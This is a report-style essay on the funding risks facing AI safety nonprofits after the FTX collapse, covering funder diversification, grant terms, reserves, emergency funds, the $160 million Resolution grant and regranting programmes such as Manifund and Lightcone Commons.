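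The FTX collapse is a strong argument for also having some history with a second funder. ARC could give up its FTX grant because it had other willing supporters. They had to know its work and have money available, but they didn't each have to be paying a quarter of its budget already.

A young group can get some of this protection from a small second grant. Suppose it gets 95% of its income from one funder and 5% from another. Its effective number of funders is only 1.1, so by that measure it depends almost completely on one funder. But the small funder has already read its work and checked its finances. If that cuts the time needed to replace the main funder from four months to two, the small grant protects the group as much as two extra months of reserves would.

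For most groups in their first two or three years, having one main funder and a small grant from another seems better than having four equal funders. The second funder's wealth should come from a different source, or both may have to cut back in the same month. The second funder must also be able to give much more if necessary, which rules out many individual donors. As the group grows, it can spend more time on fundraising and has more to lose by closing, so the case for several large funders gets stronger.

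### Freedom to disagree with a funder

Besides threatening a group's survival, dependence on a funder can limit what the group studies or says. Resource dependence theory, which Choi uses to explain why nonprofits diversify, holds that people who control money an organization needs gain power over what it does. Staff may avoid subjects they know make the funder uncomfortable, even if no one asks them to.

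After Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds in 2024, an AI safety researcher who relied on its money could reasonably have concluded that unusual or controversial topics were risky. There's no good estimate of how often researchers avoid topics for this reason, because there's no record of the papers they decide not to write.

Other income makes it easier for an organization to refuse money that conflicts with its work. The Mission Asset Fund, a San Francisco nonprofit that helps immigrants with loans and legal applications, serves many people who are in the United States illegally. During the pandemic it passed up government funding because it saw a potential conflict with that work, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. It could do so because private donors were paying for a large expansion of its emergency grants.

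Having more funders doesn't automatically give an organization more freedom. Hung and Hager call it an open question whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one. A group that would close if any of its four funders left has to avoid offending all four, and it becomes freer only when it can survive losing one. Funders who share views also tend to object to the same things, so a group that wants to be able to disagree with a funder needs funders who disagree with each other.

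Having several funders matters most for groups whose job is to criticize. SaferAI rates AI companies on safety, and its primary funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early funding round at Anthropic, a company it would have to rate. That isn't evidence that he has influenced any rating, but a reader who sees a good score for Anthropic can't easily rule it out. A second large funder with no stake in AI companies would make the ratings more credible. It therefore makes sense for a watchdog to look for several funders earlier than a research group would.

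### Where AI safety groups looked for money

Since 2022, AI safety groups have tried several ways to depend less on one funder. Most published results come from the groups' own fundraising appeals, so it is hard to tell how well each approach works for groups that failed or didn't publish results.

Public appeals have brought in large sums for a few well-known groups. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, and Lightcone's latest appeal raised about $1.5 million. The lesser-known Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had at one point raised only about a quarter of its minimum goal for 2025.

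Even at MIRI, large donors mattered far more than small ones. Moskovitz, the field's biggest donor, later gave almost three times what MIRI's public fundraiser had raised, which left MIRI more reliant on him.

MoveOn's appeal after the Madoff fraud was closer to a true small-donor campaign. It must have drawn more than 10,000 donations, since the average was under $60. Few AI safety groups can reach that many people. Those that rely on appeals also depend on how well their supporters' investments perform, as MIRI does with cryptocurrency.

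The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most obvious alternative to Coefficient Giving, and it can fund groups quickly through its volunteers' grant budgets. But most of its money comes from Tallinn, so a grantee replaces some of its dependence on Moskovitz with dependence on another early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn, one of Lightcone's most important funders, also became in effect its creditor, because he expected to hold back part of its later grants under the deal that helped pay for its FTX settlement.

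Manifund runs a website where projects publicly ask for money, and it gives regrantors budgets to spend. This can help someone who has no contacts at the large foundations, but the grantee then depends on a particular regrantor's enthusiasm and on the donors who supply the budgets. Once the Future Fund lost its donors, its regrantors could do little for their grantees.

Established groups have had more success raising money from several large funders. FAR.AI, for example, announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025. Those commitments offer less protection if many of the funders have wealth tied to AI companies.

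Government grants come from tax money, which doesn't depend directly on the price of AI shares. Choi found that nonprofits with a larger share of government grants had steadier revenue during the recession, though less steady in the good years before it. But a government grant may not cover the full cost of the work, as Nonprofit Quarterly points out, so the recipient may need more private money than before. Applications, monitoring and reporting can also overwhelm a small team.

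Government money isn't always separate from private donors' money. In 2023 the U.S. National Science Foundation opened a program for research on safe AI systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A university group that won one of those grants could still have relied partly on Moskovitz's money. Government grants also expose a group to the results of elections. A group with federal funding has reason to worry about its next renewal when a presidential adviser publicly attacks AI safety donors, as David Sacks did in 2025.

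Lightcone has gone furthest in selling services. Customers of its conference venue, Lighthaven, supplied roughly 60% of the money Lightcone needed in 2025, excluding its late mortgage payment. That figure greatly understates Lightcone's dependence on donors, because the venue didn't quite cover its own costs and so contributed nothing to LessWrong or Lightcone's other projects. Its bookings also depend partly on AI safety funding.

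Earned income tends to grow slowly. One Acre Fund, which sells seeds and other supplies to African farmers on credit, planned from the start to rely mainly on farmers' payments. It began in 2006, and by 2015 these made up 43% of its revenue, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. They reached 65% in 2022.

Earned income may also be less steady than donations. According to Choi's summary of *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer and colleagues, 2014), replacing earned income with donations made nonprofits' revenue steadier but lowered their expected revenue. So a group that starts selling services may bring in more money without being any safer.

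AI companies are the customers best able to pay for AI safety expertise. A group that tests their models for a fee gains income and access, but it depends on the companies it is supposed to judge. Selling to insurers or governments, or capping the share of income from any one developer, would be safer.

**For-profit companies.** Ought, a Future Fund grantee, had been building a research assistant called Elicit. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, which must legally pursue a public purpose as well as profit, and raised $9 million from investors. Investors can supply far more money than most foundations, and a successful product can eventually pay for itself.

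Investors want growth, and a company under pressure to grow may drop safety work that doesn't sell. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and became more of a business as it raised money from investors. Becoming a company can also close off other funding. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's emergency grants in 2022 were open only to charities and the projects they hosted. Most safety research also has no obvious customers. Scientists would pay for Elicit's product, but a group like ARC, which works on alignment theory, has nothing comparable to sell.

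## What funders can do to make their grants safer to rely on

Groups like ARC that have nothing to sell will keep depending on grants, and they can only partly protect themselves. When promised money doesn't arrive, either the grantee or a funder has to bear the loss, and in 2022 grantees bore most of it.

### Who should carry the risk

Funders can cover this risk more cheaply than their grantees can because they can pool it. Suppose a funder supports 100 groups, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of suddenly needing $300,000 because another donor fails to provide expected funding. If every group kept its own reserve, they would have to set aside $30 million in total. But in an average year only ten groups would need the money, and a shared reserve of $5.4 million would be enough in more than 99% of years.

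A smaller, shared reserve works only if the groups get into trouble independently. If all of them need help in the same month, the reserve has to be the full $30 million. If the funder itself collapses, the shared reserve is probably lost too. A reserve held by the Future Fund would have been as unreachable as its grants.

Funders also control some of the risks. In 2024 Good Ventures' grantees could only guess at plans the funder already knew, and they had to save in case its priorities changed. Good Ventures could have removed much of the need for those savings by promising long notice.

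Firmer promises make a funder less flexible. A funder that commits money for three years can't easily move it if the project goes badly or a better one appears, and a plan for AI safety work from 2023 may be out of date by 2026. Even so, funders should probably bear the risks they control, such as slow payments and changes of mind. If a funder fails, though, only money held outside it can protect its grantees.

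| Practice | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paying in full at the start | Cancellation and late tranches | A clawback |
| Holding promised money in a separate entity | A fall in the donor's wealth | The entity holds too little, or a court freezes it after a fraud |
| Multi-year terms | Frequent renewals | Later tranches never come |
| Notice and closing grants | Sudden closure | The funder fails before it can pay for them |
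| Paying for reserves | Short gaps in income, whatever the cause | A gap that outlasts the reserve |
| Limits on a funder's share | Losing all income at once | Nobody else pays the rest |
| An agreed emergency fund | The failure of one funder | All the contributors lose money together |

### Paying early and keeping the money elsewhere

Paying a grant early removes the risk of cancellation, but it can increase the amount a bankruptcy estate might claw back. Suppose a donor promises a group $300,000 over three years and goes bankrupt after six months. If the group has received one instalment of $100,000, it loses the remaining $200,000 and might have to return the $100,000. If it received the full grant at the start, it might have to return all $300,000. Full payment at the start is still much better when the donor is honest and solvent, as most are.

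Coefficient Giving usually pays soon after it approves a grant. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. Coefficient can't legally guarantee a grant until an outside partner has checked and approved it. But more than 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved received money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Grantees can therefore be almost certain of receiving an approved grant in an ordinary year, but this record is much weaker evidence about a year in which the donors' wealth disappears.

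Coefficient recommends many of its grants to donor-advised funds at two outside public charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Donors permanently give up the money they put into such a fund and can then only recommend where it should go. If Moskovitz lost his fortune, money already in those funds could still pay for grants. Coefficient doesn't seem to publish how much the funds hold, so grantees can't tell whether the balance would cover the grants Coefficient has promised.

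A separate legal entity makes grants safer only if it receives the money before anyone promises it. FTX Philanthropy was legally separate, but grant money allegedly passed through it in a single day. Longview says its calls for proposals are backed by a "pre-capitalized fund", so the money should be there before anyone applies.

Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in the summer of 2026, relies on reputation instead. Funders commit nothing in advance and can leave until they lock in their grants at the end of a round, after which they have two months to pay. If a funder doesn't pay, the platform bars them from all later rounds and tries to find replacement funders for the affected groups. The threat of a ban may persuade a donor who has second thoughts to pay, but it wouldn't help if the donor had gone bankrupt.

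The platform's tentative list of first-round funders also shows how one withdrawal can lead to another. Tallinn would give $10 million if others gave at least $10 million, and the others planned to give about $14.3 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz. Without Moskovitz, their total would have fallen to about $9.3 million, putting Tallinn's $10 million in doubt as well. An offer like Tallinn's is a good way to attract other donors, but here it could have tripled grantees' losses if Moskovitz had withdrawn, from $5 million to $15 million.

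### Longer terms, notice and reserves

Several of Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover more than one year. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, according to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

New groups get shorter terms. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its call for founders, describes first grants of 9 to 18 months and larger ones of 18 to 36 months. Founders can apply for more money whenever the work is going well, even after three months. A typical investigation takes one to three months, and approval and payment can add about another month, so a founder with a nine-month grant may need to apply again by the fifth month.

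A funder could make longer grants safer by renewing them early. If it gives two years of money and decides each year whether to add another, the grantee always has at least a year to find other funding. After the first year, the funder spends no more than it would on annual grants and only has to commit the money a year sooner.

Some funders also pay for an orderly exit. Open Philanthropy recommended a $582,000 "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations at FABRIC, which runs educational camps for students. Wild Animal Initiative (WAI), a research group in one of the areas that Good Ventures left in 2024, had a $2 million-a-year grant that lasted until 30 June 2026, two years after the announcement. That was long enough for WAI to find another funder, the Navigation Fund, which planned to give it about $1 million for the following six months. But WAI's *Update on the wild animal welfare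 funding landscape* reports only a moderate chance of Navigation Fund money for 2027 and a low chance after that.

There isn't much evidence on whether funders' exits usually succeed or what happens to grantees in the long run. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) reported this gap and surveyed funders and grantees to start filling it.

A funder that has failed can't pay its grantees' wind-down costs. The Future Fund could have added money for three months of these costs to the first payment of each large grant, on the condition that the grantee set it aside.

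Funders can also make it hard for grantees to save. Coefficient requires groups with restricted grants to return whatever they haven't spent or formally committed by the end date, unless it agrees to an extension. For grantees other than universities, it typically limits indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, to 15% of direct costs. A group with $1 million of direct costs would get at most $150,000 for everything else, which probably leaves nothing for a reserve.

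General support doesn't come with the same duty to return unspent money, so it is the natural way to fund reserves. The funder should still say in writing that saving is allowed. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warned that donors may be angry to learn that a group has been saving their money without telling them.

### Share limits and emergency funds

Long before the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of MIRI's annual budget. A limit like this pushes a group to find other donors while its main funder is still supporting it.

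In 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced fixed funding for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund with a match, paying $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds, which ran both, expected to spend much more of its time fundraising and to reject applications for lack of money.

Matching can also make income less steady. Suppose other donors give a fund $1.75 million and Open Philanthropy adds $3.5 million. If the other donors then halve their gifts, the fund loses 17% of its income under a fixed grant and 50% under a match, which also shrinks by two dollars for every dollar they withdraw.

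Strict limits are also impractical when one funder supplies most of a field's money. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion from philanthropists in 2026, roughly $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient. If Coefficient refused to pay more than half of any group's budget, and other donors gave no more than before, the total could not exceed $800 million, half the estimated amount.

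American tax law mildly limits dependence on a single funder, since a nonprofit generally has to show broad public support to remain a public charity. But Coefficient tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support, unlike money from the Good Ventures Foundation. A group could therefore pass the test even if nearly all its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

An emergency fund would cost far less than a share limit. In November 2022 funders had to invent their schemes within days. To prepare for another collapse, they could agree on the rules beforehand and keep the money in a separate account. Three months of support for 100 small teams that each spend $30,000 a month would cost $9 million, less than 1% of the field's estimated income for 2026. Covering every group for that long could cost around $400 million, so the largest organizations would still need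 their own reserves.

AI safety funders don't seem to have set up a fund like this. Lightcone Commons offers a small-scale version through its direct grants. A grantor can give a project $10,000 immediately, and the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round repays the grantor's budget. If the project wins nothing, the loss normally comes out of that budget.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant shows how a large commitment can make an organization both safer and more dependent on its funder. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that combines human researchers with AI systems to work on alignment theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Confirmation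 came only six weeks after the first conversation.

With the base, Resolution can hire a large team and buy computing power without stopping to raise money. The conditional $52 million protects it less, because that money arrives only as the organization grows. Suppose, for illustration, that Resolution spent $50 million a year. The base would last about 26 months. If Resolution earned the conditional money and its spending rose to $75 million a year, the whole $160 million would also last about 26 months. Resolution therefore shouldn't count the $52 million as extra runway.

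Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder. Replacing its $50 million a year would take an eighth of the roughly $400 million that all other donors are expected to give the field in 2026. The grant also concentrates work that used to be more spread out. Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors, has merged into Resolution.

Part of the base is a small budget that Resolution can use to fund outside research and infrastructure that other groups share. Recipients may think they have found a new funder, but the money still comes from Coefficient.

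Resolution says it is moving so quickly because AI companies are building dangerous systems with far more money than nonprofits have. It plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its approach works. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic IPO as possible sources of new money for the field, but both depend on AI company shares. FAR.AI's $30 million comes from a broader group of funders, with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main ones, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

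Starting with one funder seems reasonable for Resolution, since several donors would probably have needed much longer than six weeks to agree on a plan this large. Waiting for research success before approaching a second funder is riskier, because alignment theory may not produce a clear result for years, and much of the base could be gone by then. Even a small first-year grant from a donor without AI shares would give Resolution another donor to ask for money.

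### Investigating donors

None of these payment terms can make a fraudulent donor safe. After the FTX collapse, Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors, hired in-house lawyers and changed how its British and American charities work together. It also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

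Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of a crime wasn't the only concern, but it kept the details private, partly to protect people who had spoken in confidence. Without the details, other charities can't learn which warning signs its staff saw or what they did about them.

Most grantees had no realistic way to discover the fraud. But an investigator with time and money might have shown that the Fund's promises were unsafe without proving a crime, for example by finding that it had no endowment.

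In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) argues that Coefficient should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Young admits that this would have been uncomfortable, but thinks the need for it is obvious in hindsight.

Young's argument makes economic sense because one investigation could have served hundreds of grantees, none of whom could have paid for it alone. Lightcone spent roughly $600,000 on legal fees after the collapse, which would have paid for extensive investigation beforehand.

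It is hard to see who could have credibly investigated Bankman-Fried. If Open Philanthropy had done it, people might have dismissed the result as an attack on a rival, and Open Philanthropy could hardly have been neutral about the couple who supplied most of its own money. An investigation would also have helped only if people acted on its findings. Members of Lightcone's team had heard warnings, and Lightcone still took the grants. Young asks whether the community would listen to unwelcome findings.

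Young would welcome applications to Lightcone Commons from investigative journalists, and wants scrutiny of Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the platform itself. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the platform's two largest named funders, would be obvious subjects. But no funder on the platform can veto another's grants, so a smaller donor could pay for the work. That seems more promising than asking Coefficient to investigate its own donors.

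### Named regrantors and the comparison with 2022

Young also suspects that AI safety is back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". The Future Fund kept its regrantors' identities private so that people wouldn't change their behavior around them. Replying to Young, Austin Chen of Manifund respected the reasoning but thought the secrecy perhaps hadn't worked. Young had heard of friend groups performing for regrantors, and had heard at least one story of a regrantor giving money to people they found attractive. These reports are secondhand, but secrecy makes such stories hard to check.

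Manifund names its regrantors and publishes their grants. Its public dashboard shows, for example, that four regrantors gave Lightcone $135,000 between them. One of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that her employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Readers can take that connection into account, and grantees can see whose support they depend on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names only the grant evaluators who agree to be named, as nine of the twelve did in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

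Naming people makes conflicts of interest visible but doesn't remove them. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists founders of groups that Manifund has funded, and AI company employees who might pay for part of their own budgets. Two people on the list, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, worked at the Future Fund. Manifund says that not everyone on the list has agreed to take part. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money funders direct through them, which rewards them for attracting more of it.

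Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that part-time regrantors find projects that busy professionals miss. In its best example, Timaeus, Manifund treats the 2023 grants like an investment and calculates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. The $7.6 million figure is so high mainly because Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million. It is useful evidence that the regrantors found a team that a much larger funder later wanted, but it doesn't show how much good the research has done. The calculation also counts a move toward dependence on Coefficient as a success.

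Manifund's program is much smaller than the Future Fund's trial, which had a budget of over $100 million. In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million, and Manifund hopes to raise up to $5 million for 2026. Lightcone Commons is larger, with about $20 million planned for its first round and hopes for a similar amount every three months. Its funders, though, can read most of the evaluations before they commit.

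The bigger resemblance to 2022 is the main funder's rapid growth. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation.

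Speed isn't proof of low standards, and Coefficient expects to keep turning down many good proposals. But it is also encouraging groups to expand now, partly to prepare for a wave of new donors. If those donors don't come, the groups will have much larger budgets but the same main funder.

*Reflections on Anthropic and EA* also describes a change in the culture. It says that during the FTX boom, getting funded "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA", and that standards seem to be slipping again. Its author doesn't suspect fraud and thinks the new money will probably do good. This is one person's impression, but the author had similar worries about six months before FTX failed and regrets not publishing them.

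Those who reject the comparison with FTX point out that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, says that gifts from Anthropic employees' legitimately earned shares wouldn't be clawed back even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is very likely right, because those donors would have been solvent when they gave.

That makes money already received safer than it was in 2022, but it doesn't protect money that grantees only expect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Giving What We Can pledge, which several of Anthropic's leaders have signed, isn't legally binding. A group that hires now because it expects such gifts has no committed grant, whereas Kettnaker at least had an approval.
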